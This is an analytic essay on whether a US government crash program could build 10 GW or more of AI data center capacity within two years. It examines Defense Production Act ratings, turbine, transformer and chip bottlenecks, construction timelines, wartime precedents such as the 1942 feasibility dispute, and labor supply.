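Most of the remaining Defense Production Act powers are temporary, and Congress has been renewing them for short periods. They lapsed in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a defense bill in December 2025 moved their expiry from January 30 to September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill to extend them for another five years. The law firm Haynes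 Boone says that during a lapse agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts already awarded. A two-year program that relied on ratings would be safer if the five-year extension passed before it started.

Recent presidents have used the Defense Production Act for a wide range of purposes. President Biden declared transformers and other grid equipment essential to national defense in June 2022, which allowed subsidies, but little money for transformers followed. In 2023 he used the act to make AI companies report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in 2025. Trump has used the act for minerals and energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the latest recipient in October was a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. There is no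 clear public case of a president using the act to get turbines or transformers for an AI data center.

An AI program would also compete with other programs for priority. In June 2026 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to speed up munitions production during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties keep widening what counts as national defense. He is concerned about government interference in the economy, but the same kind of widening ruined the A-1 rating. If pipelines, missiles and data centers all come first, the ratings no longer help a supplier decide what to make.

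### Who waits when the program goes first

Berg and Ho expect that priority orders would speed up the gas plants. They are probably right about the turbines, at least for one 10 GW program, which would need about a sixth of the world's yearly turbine output. The makers could supply that if they delivered to the program first.

If gas turbine makers produce 65 GW a year, putting a 10 GW government order at the front of the queue would delay each buyer behind it by about eight weeks. But the government can't give binding orders to factories in Germany or Japan, where Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power do much of their manufacturing. GE Vernova, the largest American maker, expected to be producing about 20 GW a year by 2026. If it had to fill the whole order, its other customers would wait an extra six months.

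Some of those customers are utilities replacing old plants or meeting demand from homes and factories, but many others are building data centers. The gas plants planned for Portsmouth total 9.2 GW, almost exactly the size of the program's order, so the government could end up delaying OpenAI's 10 GW campus to build its own. The country would then have the same amount of compute, with the government running more of it. If the government wants that, it could do it more easily by taking over the Portsmouth plan.

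The buyers that rated orders displace can be hard to foresee. At the end of 2020, rated orders for Covid-19 vaccines took over production lines at Catalent, a company that fills vials for drug makers. Another Catalent customer, Horizon Therapeutics, then had a months-long shortage of its drug for a disease that threatens eyesight.

Increasing the total supply of turbines and transformers requires building new factories or adding machines and shifts to existing ones. Expanding existing plants is quicker. New factories take about as long as the program itself or longer. Siemens Energy announced a factory for large transformers in Charlotte, North Carolina, in February 2024 and planned to start production in early 2027. Hitachi Energy announced one in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. *Global Transformer Shortage in 2026* (Fazal 2026) describes similar expansions by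 other companies. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel 2026) reports that all three big turbine makers are expanding and that the Italian company Ansaldo has returned to the U.S. market.

Government money could speed some of this up. Manufacturers are reluctant to expand for a peak in demand because earlier booms collapsed, and a guarantee to buy transformers for ten years would remove that risk. But a guarantee made on the day a two-year program starts would mostly help whoever builds data centers afterward. To help the program itself, the government would have to pay for the factories, or at least reserve equipment, a couple of years before deciding to launch, much as Chevron did with its turbines.

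Aschenbrenner's 100 GW program would need about a year and a half of the world's turbine output. It couldn't get that many turbines by moving ahead of other buyers, because there would be too few of them to displace.

### Chips

Chip supply has the same problem, and chip plants take even longer to build. Exyte, a German engineering company that builds them, estimates that building one takes about 38 months in the United States and 19 months in Taiwan. Taiwanese builders work around the clock, get permits faster, and move experienced crews from one plant to the next. Even at Taiwanese speed, a plant started on the first day of a two-year program would begin production near the end, and its first chips would arrive too late to fill the data halls.

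TSMC's first plant in Arizona took longer than Exyte's American average. The company announced it in May 2020, began construction in the spring of 2021 and reached volume production around the end of 2024, about three and a half years after construction began. In 2023 TSMC counted about 12,000 workers on the site, more than the peak at Abilene. The plant needed technicians from Taiwan, nearby suppliers of very pure chemicals and gases, and lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The federal government promised up to $6.6 billion in grants. TSMC first planned to spend $12 billion in Arizona, but by March 2025 it planned to spend $165 billion on six chip plants, two packaging plants and a research center.

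A priority rating would not have supplied the experienced technicians TSMC lacked. TSMC's later Arizona plants should go faster now that it has some. Packaging, which joins processors to their memory, is another gap. When TSMC made its first Arizona wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, it still had to send them to Taiwan for this step. Most of the memory comes from South Korea.

A government could use ratings to take more of Nvidia's existing output, and the displaced customers would again be mostly American AI companies. Nvidia would have to accept the orders because it is an American company, and TSMC's plants in Arizona would have to accept them too. TSMC's plants in Taiwan would keep filling Nvidia's orders as long as ships and planes could leave the island.

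Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a conflict over Taiwan would reduce the chance that Nvidia could supply their project, though it could also make the government want the project more. These effects would occur together, because Washington is most likely to start a crash program during a confrontation with China, and the worst version of that confrontation would include a blockade of Taiwan.

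A blockade of Taiwan would affect the program within months. A wafer spends about three months in the factory and several more weeks in packaging and testing, so American buyers would receive only the chips that had already left the island and those that plants in Arizona could finish without it. The effects would last for years, because replacement plants would take at least three years to build and would need machines and technicians from abroad.

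Berg and Ho's 27 million H100-equivalents include many chips that TSMC has yet to make. In a crisis, the program would have to use the chips already in the country. The US share of the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI surveyed in 2025 was about three-quarters. If the same share of Koopmanschap and Barten's 20.2 million frontier chips is in the United States, the country has roughly 15 million, not far below the 18 million H100-equivalents in the ten-gigawatt example. Those chips are already in data centers with power and cooling. A government that lost access to Taiwan would probably get more compute by taking over these sites than by building new halls it couldn't fill with chips.

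## How fast it could be built

Even a program that had all its chips, workers and transformers on the first day would have to do the work in order. Electricians can't hang cable trays in a hall that has no roof, and technicians can't test a cooling loop until the pipefitters have closed it. The longest chain of steps that depend on one another is called the critical path, and the project can't finish in less time than that chain takes. Saving a month on a step outside the chain doesn't make the project finish sooner.

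### The critical path runs through the power plant

A data center with its own power requires two long sequences of work, one for the building and one for the power supply, which meet at a substation. For a conventional 50 MW building, the data center work takes 18 to 24 months from grading to testing. When Epoch AI dates sites from satellite images, it assumes 150 days (about 5 months) between a finished roof and first operation, while Bontigui and colleagues allow 7 to 11 months for fit-out. The estimates probably differ because crews on fast jobs start fitting out one end of a building while others are still roofing the far end.

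The power plant usually takes longer than the data center. A large new gas plant needs an air pollution permit before construction starts, and the Clean Air Act gives the permitting agency up to a year to decide on a complete application. The builder must then lay the gas pipeline, pour the turbine foundations, install the turbines and spend months testing the plant. Epoch AI estimated two to three years for a very large power plant and one to three for a very large data center. The power plant estimate is somewhat optimistic, since large American plants have taken two to six years to build and Epoch AI assumed that demand from AI would remove some of the usual obstacles. Connecting to the grid instead is no faster. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites a national average of four years for a grid connection.

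Many steps can overlap. A builder can order equipment before the design is final, pour foundations for the last building while electricians fit out the first, and put up the workers' camp during grading. Efficient gas plants combine gas turbines with a steam turbine that runs on their exhaust heat, and the gas turbines can run alone, supplying about two-thirds of the plant's full output, while crews finish the steam side. Overlapping steps is risky because an earlier step may have to change after later work has begun.

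Wartime planners mostly avoided building power plants. Gropman recounts that the War Production Board stopped work in 1942 on all but the most urgent ones because it wanted their skilled builders for munitions plants. It pooled the country's public and private utilities instead. Generating capacity grew by only 26 percent between 1939 and 1944, yet the board never had to cut anyone's electricity for lack of supply. An AI program that ran on existing plants would also avoid the slowest part of the work, building new ones, but it would take power from current users.

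### Why twice the crew doesn't take half the time

Doubling the number of electricians in a hall tends to make each worker less productive. The electricians have to share floor space, lifts and a few feet of ceiling with pipefitters and sheet metal workers. Foremen have more people to direct, so more workers wait for drawings or material. The Mechanical Contractors Association of America, whose members install pipes and ducts, roughly estimates that labor productivity falls 10 to 30 percent when trades crowd into one space and 10 to 25 percent when supervisors have too many workers to direct.

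If doubling a crew brings the association's middle allowances, 20 and 15 percent, the job needs 35 percent more hours. A task that takes one crew 100 days would then take the double crew about 68 days instead of 50. At the worst values it would take 78. The allowances may be too high, because they come from contractors' judgment rather than measurement, and contractors use them to claim compensation from owners.

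A 1980 study of overtime by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, drew largely on Procter & Gamble's building projects in Green Bay, Wisconsin. It concluded that if 60-hour weeks go on for more than about two months, the job finishes later than it would have with the same crew on 40-hour weeks. That would mean a productivity loss of more than a third. Thomas and Raynar (1997), who followed four industrial projects for a total of 121 weeks, found a loss of only 10 to 15 percent on 50- and 60-hour weeks. They blamed much of it on late materials and missing tools, because a crew working faster uses up supplies faster. Their result is probably the better guide because it covers more than one owner's sites.

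On their figures, a 60-hour week produces the same output as 51 to 54 ordinary hours. The ten-gigawatt example would then need an average of 41,000 to 43,000 workers instead of 55,000. It would need 37,000 if long hours didn't lower productivity. If the Roundtable was right, then after the first two months overtime would no longer reduce the number of workers needed. A program might still offer long hours, because overtime pay drew workers to Hanford. Abilene's figure of 8.3 person-years per megawatt counts hours worked, so it already includes the productivity lost to rushing. A planner should add a penalty only for going faster than Abilene did.

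A second shift avoids the crowding by using the hall at night, but it needs its own foremen, electricians and beds.

### Four records on one scale

The table counts months from the start of construction. First output means the first chain reaction, the first enriched uranium or the first working computers.

| Project | Work began | First output | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| B Reactor, Hanford | June 1943 | 16 months | About 21 months, with two sister reactors |
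| Paducah uranium plant | January 1951 | About 20 months | More than 3 years |
| Savannah River reactors | February 1951 | 35 months | 50 months |
| Portsmouth uranium plant | November 1952 | 22 months | 40 months |
| Colossus, Memphis | May 2024 | 3 months | 14 months, at 340 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | About February 2025 | 8 months | 14–16 months to 1 GW; complete in 2027 |
| Stargate, Abilene | Spring 2024 | About 16 months | About 29 months, at 1.2 GW |

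Du Pont built the B Reactor with very little to copy. Physicists had produced the first chain reaction only in December 1942. The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge started in November 1943, five months after work on the B Reactor began, and by mid-1944 it had reached 4 MW of heat, compared with the 250 MW planned for the B Reactor. But the B Reactor was small, about 46 by 38 feet, and the new dams on the Columbia River could supply the electricity it needed, which was mainly for its cooling pumps.

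The B Reactor started on September 26, 1944, but soon shut itself down because xenon-135, a product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons needed to sustain it. The physicists had asked for about 1,500 fuel tubes, but du Pont's engineers had included 2,004 as a precaution, and loading fuel into the extra tubes solved the problem. The first plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945, 20 months after work began and more than four months after the reactor's first chain reaction.

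The plants of the 1950s are the closest match to the ten-gigawatt example, because the government had power stations built for them. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and the Korean War began in 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the Manhattan Project's plants, expanded at three new sites. Paducah and Portsmouth repeated a uranium enrichment process that had run at Oak Ridge since 1945, and du Pont drew on its Hanford experience for the five reactors at Savannah River. Paducah got its power from two new coal plants totaling roughly 2.5 GW. For Portsmouth, a group of utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation and built two more, totaling about 2.4 GW, in a little over three years. Until those plants were ready, Portsmouth ran on power from the utilities' existing stations.

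SB Energy plans to build its 10 GW campus on the same Portsmouth land. The builders of the earlier plant had a proven design, priority under the Defense Production Act and more than 20,000 construction workers at the peak. They still took 40 months to bring the plant to full output, and it used only about a quarter as much electricity as the campus would.

Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built for 100,000 H100 chips, is the usual evidence that data centers can go up far faster. According to the investment firm BOND, outsiders told xAI the job would take 24 months, and it took 122 days. But xAI started with an existing building, a former Electrolux appliance factory. It powered the computers largely with rented gas turbines on trailers, which it ran at first without air permits, arguing that temporary machines didn't need them. So xAI didn't have to wait for the shell, the power plant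 or the permit, which are the three slowest items. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 139 MW of IT capacity after the 122 days and didn't reach 340 MW until July 2025.

Colossus 2 repeated the method in another existing warehouse in Memphis. In November 2025 Epoch AI reported that xAI expected the site to reach 1 GW of total power in February 2026, a build time of 12 months. Epoch AI later estimated that the site was well short of 1 GW in early April and past it by mid-June, which puts the build time at 14 to 16 months. That is still the fastest gigawatt-scale build on record.

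Abilene is more typical of new campuses, though its landowner had already been preparing the site for large power users and had secured a grid connection. The first buildings were running by September 2025. Epoch AI expected the whole campus to be running in the third quarter of 2026. *AI data centers updates* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives November 1 as the date of the last increase, to 824 MW of IT capacity. Epoch AI had been forecasting that date since at least September, so the date may come from a schedule rather than a satellite picture.

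Delays of this size are normal. In November 2025 Epoch AI named five campuses that would probably pass 1 GW of total power during 2026. A year later three had done so, with delays of up to about four months: Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, Colossus 2 and Abilene. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio and Microsoft's campus near Atlanta had not. Epoch AI put their IT capacity at 676 MW and 636 MW respectively. Over the same year the expected completion of Microsoft's largest campus, in Wisconsin, moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

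Of the projects now under construction, five Stargate campuses in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan come closest to the ten-gigawatt example, with a combined planned capacity of 8.1 GW. Work began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI projects that all five will be finished at the end of 2028. If they are, OpenAI and its partners will have built four-fifths of the example's capacity in about 39 months, without government priority and with the grid supplying power to two of the sites.

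### Learning curves and the Liberty ships

Defenders of a crash program can answer that builders get faster with practice, and the standard example is the Liberty ships. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1999) reports that a yard's first ship took more than six months from keel laying to delivery, but by late 1943 a ship took only 30 days. Gropman gives a smaller drop, from 105 days in July 1942 to about 50 a year later and 40 by the end of the war, perhaps because those figures are averages that include the slower yards. Labor productivity rose by about 40 percent a year.

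Economists describe such gains with a learning curve, which relates the labor in each unit to the number already built:

hours for unit n = hours for the first unit × n^(−b)

The exponent b measures how fast people learn. If b is 0.25, every doubling of the number built cuts the hours per ship by 16 percent, so the 16th ship takes half as many hours as the first and the 256th takes a quarter. At the Calship yard in Los Angeles, the first Liberty ship took 1.73 million labor hours and the fastest, three years later, took 406,000, according to ATD (2005), an association of workplace trainers. Calship built about 300 Liberty ships, and the formula gives 416,000 hours for the 300th. This close match overstates the formula's accuracy, because a yard's fastest ship takes fewer hours than its typical one.

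The curve can't show why the hours fell, because yards were adding cranes and enlarging their assembly areas as they built more ships. Thompson went back to the investment records, and the version he published in 2001 attributed much of the gain to new equipment, which reduced the estimated effect of learning by about half. Other economists, studying many kinds of wartime weapons, attributed about half of the fall in cost to experience and half to improvements that came with time regardless of volume. There is also evidence that pressure helped, because productivity rose most in plants that were already near full capacity when new orders arrived.

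Productivity also rose on some products while it fell elsewhere. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that output per unit of labor and capital in manufacturing as a whole fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944. It attributes the decline to sudden changes in what factories made, the behavior that shortages encourage, and the loss of raw materials to Japan. A crash program would cause at least the first two.

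Repetition should help with data halls, but less than it helped with ships. Abilene's eight buildings hold 1.2 GW, so 10 GW would take about 67 such buildings, and a two-year program would have to put up nearly all of them at once. If one workforce could build them one after another, the average building would need less than half the hours of the first at b = 0.25. A crew in the two-year program might fit out two halls in succession, which would save 8 percent of the hours at b = 0.25. At half that rate, which is closer to Thompson's result, it would save 4 percent. Four halls in a row would save only 9 to 17 percent. Abilene's labor figure already includes whatever its crews learned over eight buildings.

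Prefabrication is the better lesson from the shipyards. They built large sections away from the slipways, where hulls were assembled, so each hull occupied its slipway for less time and calendar time fell faster than labor hours. Prefabricated modules shorten on-site construction of a data hall in the same way. The factories that make them can also benefit from a learning curve, because they produce hundreds of identical units in sequence.

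### The price of haste

In the Manhattan Project, the Army often built plants before anyone knew how the equipment inside would work. In January 1944, while crews were building the K-25 enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Groves ordered a new factory in Illinois to replace its machines so that it could make a better version of the porous barrier K-25 needed. At Y-12, also at Oak Ridge, the first big magnets short-circuited soon after they started in late 1943, and the Army shipped 48 of them back to Milwaukee for cleaning. The Army built a third plant, S-50, in about 90 days in 1944 and closed it permanently a year after it started operating. Groves considered all of this worthwhile if it brought the bomb forward by weeks.

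Data center builders have the same trouble with chips. Meta broke ground on a data center in Temple, Texas, in 2022, then stopped and tore down a partly built structure because it was designed for older computers that gave off less heat. The redesigned data center, built for AI, began running in December 2025. Nvidia would release at least one new generation of chips during a two-year program, so planners would have to choose between freezing the design and having the newest hardware. One possible compromise, similar to Du Pont's spare fuel tubes, is to build in more power and cooling per hall than the first chips need.

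Redoing work adds about 5 percent to construction costs even on ordinary projects. Epoch AI puts the cost of everything except the computers at about $14 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. For 8 GW, 5 percent of that would be about $6 billion, or 1 percent of the example's price, and the program could easily afford several times as much. The delay matters more, because most rework falls to the electricians and technicians who finish the job.

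Long hours can also harm workers. Dembe and colleagues (2005) followed the work histories of about 10,800 Americans and found that people working at least 60 hours a week had a 23 percent higher rate of injury and illness, which is smaller than the wartime increase of about a third.

Rushed programs also leave unfinished or unwanted plants behind. In 1942 the Maritime Commission cancelled a contract with the New Orleans boatbuilder Andrew Higgins for 200 Liberty ships because there wasn't enough steel. His new yard was already partly built. At Joppa, Illinois, one of the two power stations built for Paducah, the owners replaced the main contractor in 1953 because of severe labor trouble and rising costs. Data centers may be easier to salvage. When OpenAI dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene beyond 1.2 GW, Microsoft took up 900 MW next door.

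### A calendar for ten gigawatts

Suppose the president approves the ten-gigawatt example on January 1, 2027, at five sites of 2 GW each. The calendar below makes the favorable assumptions that Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act, that priority ratings halve the wait for large transformers to about 16 months, and that turbine makers start delivering within the first year.

| Months | Dates | Data centers | Power plants |
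|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | To mid-2027 | Choose sites, freeze the design, grade land, start camps | Apply for permits, place rated orders |
| 6–15 | To spring 2028 | Foundations and shells; first fit-out | Foundations; first turbines arrive |
| 15–20 | To late summer 2028 | First halls start, on grid or temporary power | Turbine installation; first large transformers arrive |
| 20–30 | To mid-2029 | Most halls in fit-out and testing | Gas turbines start running alone |
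| 30–40 | To spring 2030 | Last halls start | Steam side finished; full output |

On this calendar, the program would have perhaps 1 GW running after 20 months and all 10 GW after about 40, which is 16 months past its deadline. The Portsmouth plant also took about 40 months in the 1950s, and the timeline for the five Stargate campuses is close to that. Because the program would be larger than either and would need twice as many workers at one time as OpenAI's pace requires, it is more likely to take longer than 40 months than to finish sooner. Without effective priority, waits for transformers and turbines could delay completion until as late as 2033.

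If a government had reserved the turbines and transformers two years ahead, it might shorten construction of the power plants to 30 months. If it ran the halls on existing power plants instead, it would be building the equivalent of eight Abilenes at the same time, which would take 29 months at Abilene's pace, five months too long. Matching Colossus 2's pace would finish the program on time, but it would require a supply of big empty warehouses and gigawatts of portable turbines.

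Aschenbrenner's forecast of a first gigawatt cluster in 2026 has held up well, but his forecast of a 10 GW cluster in 2028 has not. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that the biggest campus of 2028 will be Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW of IT capacity, whereas a 10 GW campus would have about 8 GW. The IT capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate it would reach 8 GW around the start of 2029, but the Wisconsin campus would be only half as large as the trend implies for its completion date.

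Dean's target of 10 GW by December 2027 is easier to reach because it is spread over many sites. New construction started now would add very little by then. Announced schedules are also far too optimistic. SynMax, which sells construction-tracking data, counted nearly 600 data center projects, totaling over 30 GW, that had claimed a 2026 opening. It now expects about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, to open that year. Berg and Ho's national project, also due by the end of 2027, could meet its date only through consolidation.

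Aschenbrenner projected a trillion-dollar, 100 GW cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that current growth would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around then, but that each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year between planning and use, which delays the cluster to about 2035. Part of that delay comes from investors building in steps and waiting to see the returns, which a government in a hurry wouldn't do. The rest comes from the years it takes to build data centers, power plants and chip factories. Epoch AI did not count the time needed to train workers for these projects.

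## Whether the economy could carry the program

Each program on a government's list can look feasible by itself even when the whole list requires more than the country can make. American officials ran into this problem in 1942, and historians call the argument that followed the feasibility dispute. The economists who started it devised a test that also suits an AI program. They added up everything the government wanted in a year and compared it with what the economy could produce beyond the minimum civilians needed.

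### The feasibility dispute of 1942

Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, set up a planning committee in February 1942 and made Robert Nathan, a 33-year-old economist, its chairman. Nathan's chief analyst was his former professor Simon Kuznets, who had produced the first official estimates of American national income in the 1930s.

According to the Hoover Institution's review of *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, Jim Lacey's book on the dispute, Kuznets first estimated how much the economy could produce and subtracted what civilians and civilian businesses would need. The remainder was the most that war production could take. He then checked the military's plans against the available raw materials, factories, machine tools and labor. For labor, he added up the people that war plants, civilian industry, farms and the armed forces would need and compared the total with the number who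 could work.

The War Production Board's Planning Committee had a first estimate of what the economy could produce by its opening meeting on February 20, 1942, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). The country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, with a national income of $105 billion to $110 billion, and $60 billion in 1943, with an income of about $125 billion. Pay and food for the armed forces would cost another $7 billion in 1942 and $10 billion in 1943.

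By mid-March the armed services and other agencies wanted $62.6 billion in 1942 and $110 billion in 1943. With pay and food added, the 1943 plans would have used about 96 percent of the national income and left civilians with almost nothing. Nathan and the board's chief statistician, Stacy May, told Nelson that the goals seemed "wholly impossible". They warned that chasing them would leave new plants without materials, half-made goods unfinished, and existing plants idle. They suggested halving spending on bases and housing, cutting Army weapons and ammunition by two-fifths, and not cutting planes or merchant ships. They admitted the cuts were arbitrary.

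The services trimmed their programs over the spring and summer, but Kuznets still found a wide gap in September.

| When estimated | Year covered | What the programs asked for | What the economists thought possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 1942 | $62.6 billion | $40 billion |
| March 1942 | 1943 | $110 billion | $60 billion |
| September 1942 | 1942 | $55 billion | $45–47 billion |
| September 1942 | 1943 | $97 billion, including work left over from 1942 | $75–80 billion |

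Kuznets based his September limits mainly on how fast output was growing, because he distrusted arguments based on any single shortage. A shortage of copper or steel, he wrote, might really be a shortage of components, which could come from too few plants, too few workers or bad organization. He also gave the case for setting goals too high, which was that they pushed industry to try harder, squeezed civilian production, and would do little harm if officials closely controlled what factories made first. But officials didn't have that control in 1942, and factories were well ahead of schedule on easy items and well behind on hard ones.

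Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, answered with contempt. He called the data unreliable and thought Kuznets's estimates differed too little to justify changing every goal. He preferred to trust the president, Nelson and military men who knew something about production over a board of "economists and statisticians". He recommended that the report "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men", which gave Lacey his title.

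Somervell had a point about the data, since the economists had raised their own limit for 1943 by at least a quarter in six months. But when the War Production Board discussed the report on October 6, he admitted that the 1942 goals would probably be met three months late. He also objected to the inconvenience of having to recalculate the Army's whole supply program.

Kuznets then proposed a total of $75 billion for 1943. Planes, merchant ships and aid to the Allies would take $49 billion of that if left uncut, so everything else had to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion. He suggested either cutting the goals or keeping them and scheduling the work to finish three months late. He thought the delay would work as well as a cut and meet less opposition. The board roughly followed the second option. On October 13 it resolved to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff that industry could not achieve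 the combined program, and six days later Nelson asked them which deliveries could be delayed into 1944 with the least damage. The military conceded that its goals should not far exceed what industry could make, according to HistoryNet, and both sides accepted the Controlled Materials Plan.

The Army's own supply program for 1942 fell by half between February and November. *Full Tide of War* gives $62 billion in February, $45 billion in April, $38 billion at the end of May, $40 billion in September and $31 billion in November, which was about what the Army got. The Army's February figure nearly equals the committee's March figure for all the services, so the two must count different things, but the goals clearly fell either way.

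### Were the economists right?

The economists came close for 1942. Actual output was roughly $44 billion, about 10 percent above their original limit, slightly less than Kuznets forecast in September and far less than the services had planned. The 1943 figures are weaker evidence because the services had cut their orders by then. The historian Eliot Janeway, whom Landon-Lane and Rockoff quote, put that year's finished munitions at just under $60 billion, so even with war construction the total was probably below $75 billion. The committee was too optimistic about aircraft. It thought industry could build at least 105,000 planes in 1943, but officials eventually scheduled 86,000.

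Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, drew on the board's documents and found that Kuznets and Nathan changed war spending in 1942 and 1943. He also found that the limit they identified on how far civilian living standards could fall shaped the economy for the rest of the war. In his account, the dispute also contributed to the decision on how large the armed forces would be. The services had planned for 14 million people and peaked at about 12 million.

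Lacey also makes the larger claim that the economists' findings delayed the invasion of France from 1943 to 1944. The Hoover Institution's reviewer accepts most of this but calls the book's subtitle, *How U.S. Economists Won World War II*, hyperbole. The claim is weaker than the reviewer suggests, because Roosevelt had decided in July 1942 to invade North Africa that autumn, and General Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, already expected this to rule out France in 1943. The economists gave the generals another strong reason to wait.

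In September 1942, Nathan and his colleague Fred Searls agreed that unnecessary building was the country's biggest waste of resources. Searls noted that it drew workers away from the places where war plants most needed them. Each new factory had looked useful to the officer who ordered it, but many would have had no copper or steel to work with.

### The same test on an AI program

As a share of national output, private spending on AI is already much larger than spending on the Manhattan Project or Apollo was at its peak. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was nearing $1 trillion a year. American companies account for most of that spending.

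| | Spending a year | Equivalent share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion in today's economy | 0.4% |
| Apollo at its peak | $244 billion in today's economy | 0.8% |
| 10 GW in two years | $275 billion | 0.9% |
| AI capital spending, 2026 | nearly $1 trillion | 3% |
| 100 GW in two years | $2.75 trillion | 9% |
| War production judged possible for 1943 | $60 billion at the time | 48% of national income |

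The 10 GW and 100 GW rows use the example's price of $55 billion per gigawatt. By this measure, the economy could easily carry the 10 GW program. It could even carry Aschenbrenner's 100 GW, in the sense that Americans have given up a far larger share of their output before.

Kuznets's checks on particular resources are harder to pass. The 100 GW program would need at least a million construction workers at its peak, about one in eight of the industry's current workforce, and 30 to 40 percent of all electricians. The economy as a whole could release that many people, but too few of them could do electrical work such as wiring a substation.

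A government project with the Manhattan Project's share of national output would spend about an eighth of what companies already spend, and one with Apollo's share would spend about a quarter. Berg and Ho found that if private purchases followed their trend, American spending on AI hardware would be about $230 billion a year, nearly the same as an Apollo-sized budget. A government with that budget would therefore buy roughly the chips and data halls that companies were going to buy anyway.

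Berg and Ho estimate that under a national project, training runs would reach a given size about two years sooner, and that pooling compute alone would account for about one of those years.

More recent figures make pooling look even more effective. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. If three-quarters of the 16 million chips then running were in the United States, a government that pooled them all would have had about seven times OpenAI's compute without building any new data centers. But its current users would have to give it up. Much of the rest runs the recommendation systems behind Facebook and Instagram or serves cloud customers who pay by the hour.

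The economy would have more trouble supporting scenarios in which the state adds capacity. The ten-gigawatt example would raise spending by about a quarter in an industry that already waits years for turbines and transformers, so much of the money would raise prices or move equipment from one buyer to another. Similarly, Epoch AI reported that hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for a tight supply.

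A government can spend more than private investors would if it is willing to devote a much larger share of the country's output to compute. Epoch AI calculated that once the leading companies have absorbed most of the world's compute, quadrupling theirs every year would require spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks private investors could sustain that only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster. A government could in principle tax and borrow for it, but three years of doubling would bring annual spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's GDP, and the number of electricians would have to grow at roughly the same pace.

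### Spare labor, then and now

The United States could add a war program to its civilian economy in 1940 because so many people were out of work. *The National Product and Its Composition* (Crum, Fennelly and Seltzer, 1942) gives estimates for the spring of 1940 ranging from 8 million to 11.5 million unemployed, and settles on 8.5 million. By January 1942, about 4.5 million workers had gone into industry and 1.5 million into the armed forces. Population growth and people leaving self-employment or work at home had added 1.5 million job seekers, so about 4 million people were still looking for work.

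For more than a year, arms production grew without reducing civilian consumption. Between July 1940 and June 1941, aircraft output rose 127 percent and shipbuilding more than 130 percent, while department store sales rose 11 percent. Car sales in the first four months of 1941 were 35 percent higher than a year earlier, and builders put up 22 percent more private houses in the first five months than a year earlier. Crum and colleagues attributed this to "idle men who could be put to work in idle plants". By the autumn of 1941, the armed forces and civilian firms were competing for skilled labor, metals and plants, so further increases in arms output required cuts in civilian production.

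Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is nearly 7 million people in a labor force of about 170 million. In 1940, 8.5 million people were unemployed, about 15 percent of a much smaller workforce, and many had been out of work for years. To match the 1940 rate, the country would need about 25 million people out of work. At 4 percent, most of the unemployed are between jobs and will find work without the government's help.

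An AI program would therefore start where the war program stood in late 1941, with the easy gains already used up. It would also lack the second reserve of workers that wartime employers had. In 1940 about 26 million women of working age kept house and did no paid work, and Crum and colleagues expected some 3 million extra workers to come from them and from students. Most American women now have jobs. Women hold only about 4 percent of jobs in the construction trades, though, so a program that offered short training, regular hours and childcare might find some of its beginners among them, but it would not find journeymen.

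### Who loses the workers

Homebuilders may already be losing workers to data centers. *The economy's thirst for data centers is using up workers homebuilders need* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that contractors working on houses shed 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those working on data centers, factories and offices added 80,600. Even if every worker who left housing had moved to the other group, they would account for only about a third of its growth, and the rest came from outside both groups.

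The consulting firm KPMG looked at pay in the dozen states where data center building is heaviest. Electricians, plumbers and workers who install cooling systems there saw their weekly pay rise nearly 7 percent a year between early 2024 and early 2026. Pay across all industries nationwide rose about 4 percent a year. In the first quarter of 2026, pay at electrical contractors on non-residential work was 6.7 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with 2.6 percent at residential ones. That was the widest gap since at least 2000, according to KPMG.

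These figures are better evidence of a shortage than national median pay for electricians, which rose only 1.3 percent in the year to May 2025. They are a year more recent, distinguish between types of contractor, and measure weekly pay, which probably captures overtime. They also show that the shortage is concentrated on the jobs an AI program would compete for.

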